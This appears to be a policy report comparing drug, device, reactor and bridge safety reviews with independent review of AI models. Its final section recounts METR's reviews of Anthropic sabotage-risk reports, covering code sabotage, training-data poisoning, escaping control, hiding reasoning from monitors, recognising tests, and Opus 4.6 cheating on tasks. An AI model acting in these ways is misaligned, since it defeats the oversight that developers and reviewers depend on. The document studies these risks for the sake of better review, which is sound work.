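For most new drugs in the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and the European Commission makes the legal decision. The EMA's main scientific committee consists largely of experts from national medicines agencies. It appoints two of its members to lead separate assessments, each with a team. Both teams normally report by day 80. By day 120 the committee agrees on a list of questions for the company, and the day count pauses until the company answers. The committee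 may ask more questions on day 180, which pauses the count again. It must give its opinion by day 210, and the Commission usually has 67 days after that to decide.

The 210 days therefore cover only the reviewers' time. The company usually gets about three months to answer the first list of questions and one month to answer the second, and can ask for longer. If it takes the usual time, about 330 days pass before the opinion and nearly 400 before the Commission's decision, which is slightly longer than a standard FDA review. For medicines of major public health interest, the EMA can shorten the assessment to 150 days.

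The FDA's review clock keeps running while a company answers routine questions, so a slow answer leaves reviewers less time. Under the European system, a slow answer delays the decision instead. That would suit AI reviews, in which outside testers may have only a week or two before a release and may spend part of it waiting for the developer to fix their access. The FDA has an advantage in its use of data, because its reviewers routinely reanalyse individual patients' records, whereas the EMA has traditionally relied on the company's analyses and began a pilot with patient-level data in 2022.

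### Expert panels for high-risk devices

The FDA itself decides whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale, and by law must do so within 180 days. In the EU, manufacturers instead pay a notified body, a private or public organisation that the authorities have designated to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses its notified body, so the body has a commercial reason to be accommodating. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 added a check by independent experts for implants in the highest risk class, such as artificial heart valves, and for certain powered devices that deliver drugs into the body or remove substances from it.

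In this procedure, the notified body writes an assessment of the manufacturer's clinical evidence, then sends it to an expert panel with the manufacturer's documents. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion. It should give one if the device is new in a way that could have a major effect on health, or if similar devices have shown a worrying change in their risks or in the number of serious incidents. If the panel decides to give an opinion, it must do so within 60 days of receiving the documents.

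The notified body does not have to follow the panel's opinion, but it must justify any departure in writing, and the Commission publishes both documents. If the panel misses the 60-day limit, the notified body may certify the device without an opinion. Certificate renewals are exempt from panel review, as are changes to an existing device if its manufacturer shows that they do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

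| Review | Time limit | What changes the date | If reviewers are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug with a new active ingredient, standard | 10 months after the 60-day filing date | A major amendment can add three months | The drug stays off the market |
| FDA, the same, priority | 6 months after the 60-day filing date | A major amendment can add three months | The drug stays off the market |
| EMA, standard | 210 days | The clock stops while the company answers questions | The drug stays off the market |
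| EMA, accelerated | 150 days | The clock stops while the company answers questions | The drug stays off the market |
| EU expert panel, high-risk device | 21 days to decide whether to advise, 60 days for the opinion | No stops in the regulation | The notified body may go ahead |

Letting a product proceed once a time limit passes protects companies from delays by an understaffed reviewer, but it also gives a company that controls the flow of information a reason to provide it slowly. Developers who accept a review clock for AI models would probably want the panel's version. If that version is used, the clock should start only when the reviewers have everything they need, just as the FDA's clock depends on a complete application.

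### What the public may read

After a decision, regulators publish a version of the evidence. Who writes these documents varies, and this affects how much a reader can learn from them.

| Document | Who writes it | What they may leave out | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval package for a drug | FDA reviewers and managers, with some correspondence with the company | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details | Within 30 days of approval if the active ingredient is new; otherwise within 30 days of a third public request |
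| FDA summary review, part of the package | FDA | The same | Within 48 hours of approval, unless it needs redaction |
| Summary of safety and effectiveness data, for an approved high-risk device | The company usually drafts it; the FDA edits and issues it | The same | When the FDA announces the approval |
| 510(k) summary, for a device that the FDA has cleared as equivalent to one already on sale | The manufacturer | Confidential details, which the manufacturer leaves out when writing it | Within 30 days of clearance |
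| European public assessment report, for a drug | EMA, from its committee's assessment | Commercially confidential information and personal details | Promptly after the Commission's decision, with no fixed number of days |
| EU summary of safety and clinical performance, for implants and other devices in the highest risk class | The manufacturer; a notified body validates it | The manufacturer writes it for publication, so there is normally no redaction | After validation, with no fixed number of days |

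The FDA's package is the most informative of these because it includes the reviewers' own work. By law, the summary review must cover the conclusions of every discipline on the team, critical issues, disagreements with the company and within the team, and how the agency resolved those issues and disagreements. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. A manager who disagrees must write a separate explanation, so readers can see both views. Erick Turner's team used such reviews to find the antidepressant trials that were missing from the journals.

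The manufacturer's summaries have other advantages. An EU summary of safety and clinical performance must describe alternative treatments and remaining risks, and if patients are likely to use the summary, it must include a section they can understand. The manufacturer must also update it at least once a year if new clinical data require it. The notified body checks the summary against the technical file, but the manufacturer chooses the wording and emphasis. The manufacturer of a device cleared in the US can avoid publishing a summary by promising to send the safety information to anyone who asks in writing.

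System cards most resemble the manufacturer's summaries, except that no outside body validates them. If an AI review produces a public summary, the FDA's model is better to copy. The reviewers should write the summary, record their disagreements and approve a final version that the developer cannot edit. The developer could still ask for redactions, as drug companies do.

### Rejected drugs

The approval package exists only for drugs that the FDA approves. For decades the agency treated its complete response letters as confidential, so the company alone decided what investors, doctors and patients learned about a rejection. European law, by contrast, requires the EMA to publish its reasons when it recommends refusing a drug. The EMA also publishes information on applications that companies withdraw before a decision.

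FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with the companies' press releases and published the results in 2015, as Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts. The letters gave 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, about 14 per cent. When the agency wanted a new clinical trial, companies left this out about 40 per cent of the time, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Peter Lurie and colleagues, who made the comparison, found that seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients and that only one of the matching press releases mentioned it. The omitted trials and deaths would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to invest or to join a study, though the problem is smaller than the 14 per cent figure makes it look, because a press release need not list every minor fault in a factory's paperwork.

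In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters (CRLs) in one database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that all of them concerned products the agency had later approved, and that most were already in the approval packages. A more important change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. Outsiders could now check a company's announcement while it still affected decisions. In BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*, analysts said that companies had changed how they communicated rejections. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 comparison with newer letters.

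The FDA's policy of publishing its rejection letters has a weak legal basis. Jungman (2025), a lawyer and former FDA chief of staff, noted that one of the agency's regulations forbids it to disclose even the existence of an application before approval. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to stop publishing the letters, arguing that some gave competitors a guide to winning approval. If publication continued, the company wanted advance notice and ten days to contest what the agency intended to reveal. The FDA stopped releasing letters that month, confirmed the pause in July and resumed a few days later. It also proposed changes to the statute and its own rules to strengthen the policy's legal basis, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. By 12 November it seemed to have paused publication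 again, according to Liu's (2026) *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

The practical obstacle is redaction. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, favoured publishing the letters but later said the agency lacked the staff to redact them. Reviewers of AI evaluations could reduce that work by writing a short public account and a confidential annex from the start. Giving the developer ten days to object to specific passages would be reasonable, provided the account is then published whether or not the developer likes its conclusion. Otherwise readers would again depend on the developer to learn what the reviewers found.

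### Deadlines and the quality of decisions

The FDA's modern deadlines come from a 1992 law that also introduced the industry fees. Before then, companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS, complained of long waits. The fees paid for more reviewers, and approvals came faster. Critics feared that staff would approve doubtful drugs to meet the deadlines.

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that after 1992 the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before its review deadline. Those drugs were more likely than others to have problems later, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a severe warning on the label. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

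*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found a similar pattern in different data. The study followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new severe warning or a public safety notice from the agency. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. Drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those with longer reviews.

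Both studies are observational, so the deadline may not be what causes the safety problems. A drug with confusing evidence takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline and also more likely to cause problems later. The low rate among the fastest reviews fits this explanation, since the agency can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021), partly avoids this problem by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals increased in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, in several countries. Drugs approved in those periods had more reports of serious harm afterwards. Staff may still hold some kinds of drug for the end of the year, but there is less reason to expect those drugs to be riskier.

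Together, the studies suggest that rushing to finish a review does some damage, but that a short review isn't necessarily harmful. The deadline for an AI review should therefore allow an extension when serious questions remain near the end. The pressure to finish is stronger for an AI release than for a drug decision, because the developer sets the date, often with a competitor's launch in mind. Agreeing on tests and thresholds early, as in a Registered Report, would relieve some of that pressure.

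### The voucher experiment

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which would give selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. A multidisciplinary team would examine the material in advance and then discuss it in a one-day meeting. The company had to submit the manufacturing section and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, and could submit most of the rest before its trial ended. The one to two months therefore covered only the last part of the review. The agency could also take longer if the main trial gave ambiguous results.

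Reading evidence as it arrives is a sensible way to save time. The disputes were mostly about who chose the drugs and who decided whether to approve them. Companies qualified by serving national priorities, which by October 2025 included lower prices, according to the FDA's announcement of the first nine vouchers. A council of senior officials, many of them recently appointed, oversaw the reviews. Sanofi reportedly asked to give up its voucher for the diabetes drug Tzield after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, interfered in the review. Her successor confirmed the interference in a memo, according to BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*. At a public hearing on 4 June 2026, large drug companies and others asked the agency to be more open about how it chose and reviewed products.

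Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency awarded no vouchers after that. Reuters reported on 12 November that officials had shelved the programme and that applications for new vouchers were not progressing. An FDA spokesperson denied this to BioSpace (*FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*) and said the work was continuing. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 had won approval by then. The nine still in the programme may return to the standard timetable under career scientists, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

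Nobody can yet tell whether the faster approvals were less safe. In the study by Downing and colleagues, drugs that had a safety event typically had their first one about four years after approval. For the voucher drugs, that would be around 2030. Researchers will be able to compare their safety with that of other drugs because they will still be on sale with the same active ingredients. An AI model may be replaced several times in four years, so its reviewers would have to collect evidence on their own accuracy much sooner.

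## Independent review before use in engineering

The designer of a new reactor or bridge has to argue that it will be safe before anyone has built it. A drug company can show regulators what happened to patients who took its drug, but the designer's evidence consists mainly of drawings, calculations and tests of parts. An engineering reviewer has to judge whether the design will withstand the loads and accidents it may meet, whereas a journal referee judges whether a finished study supports its conclusion. Engineering reviewers often repeat the designer's calculations, and they report before the public depends on the design.

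Engineers call the designer's argument a safety case. Like an AI developer's risk report, it covers what could go wrong, what would prevent it and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

In the United States, a standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants. Congress created the committee in 1957, when the NRC's predecessor licensed reactors. The Commission appoints up to 15 members to four-year terms, according to the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*. The committee is independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners. Most of its meetings are open, and members of the public may ask to speak, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on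 Reactor Safeguards*.

The FDA can largely choose which drugs its advisers see, but the NRC has no such choice about new power reactors. The U.S. Code's *License applications* requires the NRC's advisory committee to review every application to build or operate one and to write a report, which the NRC must publish except for any classified parts. But the committee reviews later amendments to a permit or licence only if the NRC specifically refers them.

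A company normally needs permission twice, first to build the plant and then to operate it. Each time, the NRC's staff examine the application and write a safety evaluation. A subcommittee of the advisers questions the company and the staff. The full committee then meets and sends a letter of advice to the Commission, which makes the decision.

### The review of the Kemmerer reactor

The committee's letter on a proposed reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows what this kind of review can achieve. TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build the plant, which would be cooled by liquid sodium and produce 336 megawatts of electricity in steady operation.

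| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | TerraPower submits its application |
| June 2024 to June 2025 | The committee writes four letters on parts of the design and the methods behind it |
| 3 October 2025 | TerraPower submits revisions to the application |
| 8–9 and 21–23 October 2025 | A subcommittee questions TerraPower and the NRC's staff |
| 5–6 November 2025 | The full committee meets |
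| 16 November 2025 | The committee sends its letter |

The committee supported the permit in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. It concentrated on what was new or unusual in the design: how the reactor limits the heat it produces, how it removes heat without pumps, how it contains radioactive material, and whether the safety case as a whole was good enough. TerraPower was the first company applying to build a power reactor to decide which accidents matter by estimating how often each would happen and how much harm it would do.

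Some of the most useful questions concerned accidents that TerraPower had left out. Designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors of this type considered an accident in which the fuel melts and shifts into an arrangement that speeds up the nuclear reaction. TerraPower leaves this accident out of its safety case because the company considers it too unlikely to be credible. It also plans barriers that are allowed to leak at higher rates than those in earlier reactors. The committee thought other improvements would probably more than compensate for this, and that TerraPower could reasonably expect to justify its approach. But it postponed its judgement until the company applies to operate the plant, when the accident analysis should be complete.

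The committee treated smaller assumptions in the same way. TerraPower assumed in its analysis that no more than one control rod would be pulled out of the core by mistake. (Control rods slow the reaction, so removing them raises the power.) A device prevents the removal of several rods at once, but TerraPower had not classified it as safety equipment. The company said it would reconsider the classification before its next application, and the committee agreed that it should.

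The method also limits the radiation dose from each accident, allowing higher doses for rarer accidents. Accidents with a frequency below 5 in 10 million per year, or once in two million years, have no fixed limit, but designers must still look for cases in which slightly worse conditions would have far worse consequences. The committee found TerraPower's preliminary report unclear about how the company would judge such cases. TerraPower then said it would examine any scenario with an estimated frequency of at least 1 in 10 million per year, and any rarer scenario with a dose above 1,000 rem at the site boundary over 30 days. The committee can check this commitment when it reviews the operating licence.

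The committee listed eight matters for special attention at that stage, including sodium fires, earthquakes, tests of the passive cooling and the uncertainty in the calculations. It considered the design good enough to start building, but recorded what TerraPower still had to prove before operating the plant. A reviewer who examines an AI model's checkpoint during training could write a similar list of questions that the developer would have to answer before release.

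The review also had limits. The committee relied on documents and on discussions with TerraPower and the staff, and it reported no calculations of its own in its letter, so its work was closer to a document review than to independent testing. The staff were also still finishing their evaluation. The day before the full committee met, Mallecia Sutton emailed it drafts of two chapters and warned that they could still change (*KU1*, 2025). The committee had already spent five days on the project in October, but reviewers who receive a draft need to know whether the final version differs from it.

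### The 2025 order and the licensing deadlines

In his order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump argued that the NRC guarded against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of having less nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC had authorised since, only two had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. These figures show a steep decline, but not how much of it the NRC caused, because construction costs and demand for electricity also affect whether companies build reactors.

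Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires, and to limit the committee's focus to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". He also called for fixed deadlines of at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most a year to decide whether an existing one could continue operating. The deadlines should pause only when the applicant is at fault. If the NRC is late, it would lose money because the hourly fees it charges applicants would be capped, but the order does not let a reactor go ahead without a decision.

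The NRC has started to organise its procedures around these limits. In November 2026 it published new rules for hearings in which someone contests a licence. Most applications for new commercial reactors will follow an 18-month schedule, and simpler cases will usually follow a 12-month one, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Judging by the Kemmerer review, 18 months is demanding. Almost 20 months passed between TerraPower's application and the committee's letter, and that was only for permission to build. The NRC still said its staff had finished significantly ahead of their original schedule. The advisers accounted for little of those 20 months. Their letter came less than six weeks after the first subcommittee meeting on the application. One likely reason is that the committee had already reviewed several of TerraPower's methods separately, including its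 plan for testing the fuel. Early review of AI test methods, as in a Registered Report, could save time in the same way.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows the committee's work (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The Commission will no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications, and the rule removes wording that allowed the Commission to refer amendments. The committee will also stop its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research and lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. Its reviews will exclude physical security and emergency planning outside the plant. The Commission can still ask the committee to study a particular matter.

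The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reform would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it. His support carries some weight because he knows the work, but the Commission that wrote the rule also appoints the committee's members. The NRC estimates savings of less than $400,000 a year, so the argument for the rule depends mainly on whether it speeds up decisions or improves the advice.

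Congress may write the narrower role into law. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), but the Senate has not yet acted. Representative Diana Harshbarger, who supports the bill, said it would direct the committee to novel, safety-significant questions about reactor design that it had not already acted on (EIN Presswire, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*).

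It makes sense to concentrate scarce experts on new questions, and the Kemmerer letter suggests that this can work, because the committee already chose its topics that way and still found eight matters to pursue. The risk is that a new question will be mistaken for an old one. A familiar component can behave differently in a new design, and a small amendment can undermine an assumption that the committee relied on years before. If the people who want the amendment also decide that it raises nothing new, the experts may never hear of it.

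### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed. Its main span fell onto a road open to traffic and hit eight vehicles. One bridge worker and five people in the vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to design errors that an independent check had missed.

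A company called MCM was in charge of the project's design and construction, and it hired FIGG Bridge Engineers as the designer. The Florida Department of Transportation was responsible for oversight but had delegated that oversight to the university. According to the NTSB's account of the contracts, FIGG itself hired the firm that was to check its own design, Louis Berger.

FIGG had first planned to give the review to another of its own offices, which the state's rules did not allow. According to the engineering magazine ENR, FIGG negotiated with Louis Berger in August 2016 and reduced the fee from Louis Berger's bid of $110,000 to $61,000, while saying that the scope remained the same. Louis Berger also shortened its schedule from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements.

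The smaller budget did not pay for a complete check. The bridge was a truss, a frame of straight members that meet at joints called nodes. Louis Berger did not evaluate the nodes where the truss met the deck and the canopy, or the stages of construction. An unfinished bridge may carry its weight differently from a finished one, so a bridge that would be adequate when finished can still fail during construction.

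The fatal error was in one of the joints that the check had omitted, the node where members 11 and 12 met the deck. The load on the node was almost double FIGG's figure, as Construction Dive reports, and FIGG had also overestimated the node's resistance to shear, the force that makes one part slide past another. This was an error of calculation rather than a subtle error of judgement, so a competent engineer who repeated the calculation independently would have had a good chance of finding it.

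A second opportunity to catch the problem came three weeks before the collapse, when the concrete began to crack. The cracks grew, and new ones appeared. Days before the bridge fell, they were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019). FIGG did not recognise what the cracks meant. It planned to retighten the steel rods inside member 11 and did not obtain an independent review of that plan. The bridge collapsed while crews were retightening the rods.

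The NTSB considered the tightening a design change, so a professional engineer should have reviewed, signed and sealed it. According to Equipment World's *NTSB*, this did not happen. The independent check of 2016 could not have covered this repair, because nobody had planned it yet. Even after a perfect review of the original drawings, the repair would have needed its own, shorter review when FIGG proposed it.

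The investigators named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause of the collapse and Louis Berger's inadequate review as a contributing factor. They also found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for this kind of independent review. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, blamed "errors in bridge design, inadequate peer review and poor engineering judgment", as quoted in the AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*. The university said it had relied on professionals to tell it about safety concerns.

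The NTSB recommended that the Florida Department of Transportation require staff to monitor and inspect bridge projects with uncommon designs. That would put someone from outside the design firm on site when cracks appear. A task committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers later published a commentary on the recommendations, *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, which emphasised the need to define roles and responsibilities in projects where one contract covers both design and construction. In Miami, the state, the university, the builder, the designer and the checker each had some part in making the bridge safe, and each could assume that another had dealt with the problem.

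### Scope, independence and later changes

The two reviews differed most in how clearly they marked their limits. The Kemmerer letter shows which parts of the design the committee examined and which it left for later. Someone who knew only that an independent firm had checked the Florida bridge would have assumed that the check included the joints. Similarly, if a system card reports that outside experts tested a model but omits what they had no time or access to test, readers will tend to assume that the testing was complete.

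When a developer shortens a review, for example from three weeks to one, the testers should therefore list the tests they dropped and make no claim about the abilities those tests would have measured. The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues proposed would have space for this list and for the terms on which the developer chose and paid its testers. Such terms explained much of what went wrong in Florida.

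The bridge also shows that a reviewer from a separate company may not be independent. Louis Berger was outside FIGG, as the state's rules required, yet FIGG selected it, negotiated its fee and set its schedule. An AI developer has similar control when it invites testers and decides when their access begins and ends. The reactor committee is better protected, because the companies it reviews do not appoint it and the law guarantees that it sees each application. But the Commission it advises can reduce the committee's work, as the 2026 rule does. A reviewer of AI systems would need protection from both the developer and any authority that wants a quick approval.

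A review can be independent even if the party under review pays for it. Applicants pay the NRC for its staff's time, and drug companies pay fees to the FDA. But the party under review should not be able to bargain over how thorough the review will be. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could set the budget for each review.

The failed repair in Miami has the closest parallel in AI. FIGG changed the bridge because it had noticed a problem, and the change brought the bridge down. AI developers also make late changes to fix problems, such as retraining a model after testers find a way around its safeguards. The repaired model is a new configuration, and the repair may fail or cause a fault elsewhere. Developers should at least tell the testers about the change and give them time to repeat the tests it could affect.

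Developers change their software so often that telling reviewers about every change would be impractical. Engineers have formal rules for deciding which changes to an approved reactor, aircraft or vehicle need a new review. The bridge case supports, at a minimum, having someone other than the author check a change before use if it responds to a warning sign or affects a part on which the safety case depends.

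### Where the comparison with AI fails

An engineer who checks a bridge starts with much agreed knowledge, including codes that specify the loads a bridge must carry and how to calculate the strength of a joint. Two competent engineers with the same drawings should get similar answers, and if one finds twice the load that the other did, at least one of them is wrong. This is why the investigators could call FIGG's figures errors rather than one side of a professional disagreement.

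Reactor engineers also agree on what counts as a failure. They must control the reaction, remove the heat and contain the radioactive material, and regulators limit the dose that people nearby may receive. TerraPower could therefore classify possible accidents by frequency and harm, and the committee could ask about any that were missing.

Reviewers of AI models have much less to check against. There is no accepted list of the ways a frontier model could cause a disaster, and no way to calculate from its weights how often it will deceive a user or what an attacker could do with it. Reviewers have to run tests, and the results depend on the test harness and on how hard the testers try. Developers also largely set their own thresholds. OpenAI judged Astra's cybersecurity capability on a scale it had written itself, and an outside reviewer who thought the scale too lenient would have had no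 equivalent of an engineering code to cite.

The difference is smaller for designs without much precedent. TerraPower's licensing method and its approach to containment were both new. The committee dealt with this partly by comparing the reactor with earlier sodium-cooled designs, and it expected the new one to be safer overall. AI reviewers can also compare a model with its predecessors, but the comparison is less reassuring because a new model is usually more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous, whereas a new reactor usually has to be at least as safe as the old ones. Such a comparison can also hide a danger, as it did in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

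AI lacks codes like those in engineering, which makes it harder for reviewers to check work with an independent calculation that has a right answer. An AI review can still have a written scope, a budget that the developer cannot cut, and a rule that reviewers must be told about late repairs. But approval from an AI review should carry less weight than an engineer's approval of a bridge, because it depends more on the reviewer's judgement and on tests that another expert might have designed differently.

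<!-- Note to editor, not for print: this section does not yet cover aircraft certification, the 737 MAX, Gateway 2 or high-rise checking. The research list had no pages on them and stated that they need new research, not memory. The bridge case rests on excerpts and gives only one NTSB recommendation; the full NTSB report still needs reading. -->

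## Outside reviews of AI developers' reports and tests

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. METR recorded what it received, what else it asked for and how Anthropic responded, so readers can follow the reviews from start to finish. Outside testers have also examined models directly, some before release and some after, usually with less information and time than METR had for these reviews.

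### The first review of a risk report

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The draft covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or escaping the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

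METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied the uncut draft, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its behavioural tests, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic also let METR question staff in writing and on calls, and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

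METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. For example, it asked the company to confirm that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that METR knew of every tool or technique that would substantially improve the model's performance. Anthropic's answers remain confidential. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. This is a sensible way to catch a false or careless answer, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

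The checklist led to the most important correction. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on monitors that read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who read only the published report could not have found this error.

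METR agreed that the risk was low, but it had three significant objections. It thought Opus 4 might act on a misaligned goal without writing out any reasoning first. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it and behave better as a result, which would make Anthropic's behavioural tests less informative. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data, and that difficulty depends heavily on the company's own precautions.

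A smaller objection from METR concerned Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks in a very expensive harness, such as one that runs the model 1,000 times and takes the most common answer, but did not think this would make the model dangerous.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

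Anthropic made short redactions and marked each one in the public report. They covered how it filters data and trains models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. Of these, METR considered only the differences between models important to its assessment. It agreed that Anthropic could keep those details secret but asked for a public summary. The final report therefore states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

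### The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and sent METR a draft sabotage report six days later. METR also received five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the reason Anthropic gave for each redaction. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the five passages would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

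Some of what Anthropic disclosed to METR in private messages changed METR's view. The SHADE-Arena test measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should also have published what it disclosed privately.

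METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough. Many of these tests place the model in artificial situations, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave differently than in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR also listed evidence of misbehaviour from other sources. In its own measurements, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and detection methods for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs.

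METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed some mild faults, such as cheating on a programming task, they could also have missed worse ones, such as sabotage. It was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

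METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second review, under the same title, which dropped two significant and six minor issues. In one of these, METR had objected to Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, because they might also arise in other stages of training. Both main objections remained. METR published the two reviews together and recommended the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Readers can therefore see which problems Anthropic fixed only after METR raised them.

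### The review of the automated-research section

In a section of its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in AI or other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey, because the model had reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed the survey questions, details of the follow-up, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

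The survey's wording had problems that readers could not have seen in the report. The lowest estimate employees could choose was that the model was unlikely to replace a researcher within three months, defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent and one who thought it was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also described the abilities it asked about as ones "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do. METR's own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

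METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which treated full automation of AI research as the point at which the danger begins. Ruling out full automation does not rule out an enormous acceleration in progress. That could still happen if AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people chose only the overall direction.

The May review, which was narrower but had more of the underlying material, also corrected a mistake in the survey result that the first review had missed. Anthropic had contacted five employees and counted one of them as a "no", although that person had never directly answered the question. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers to "no".

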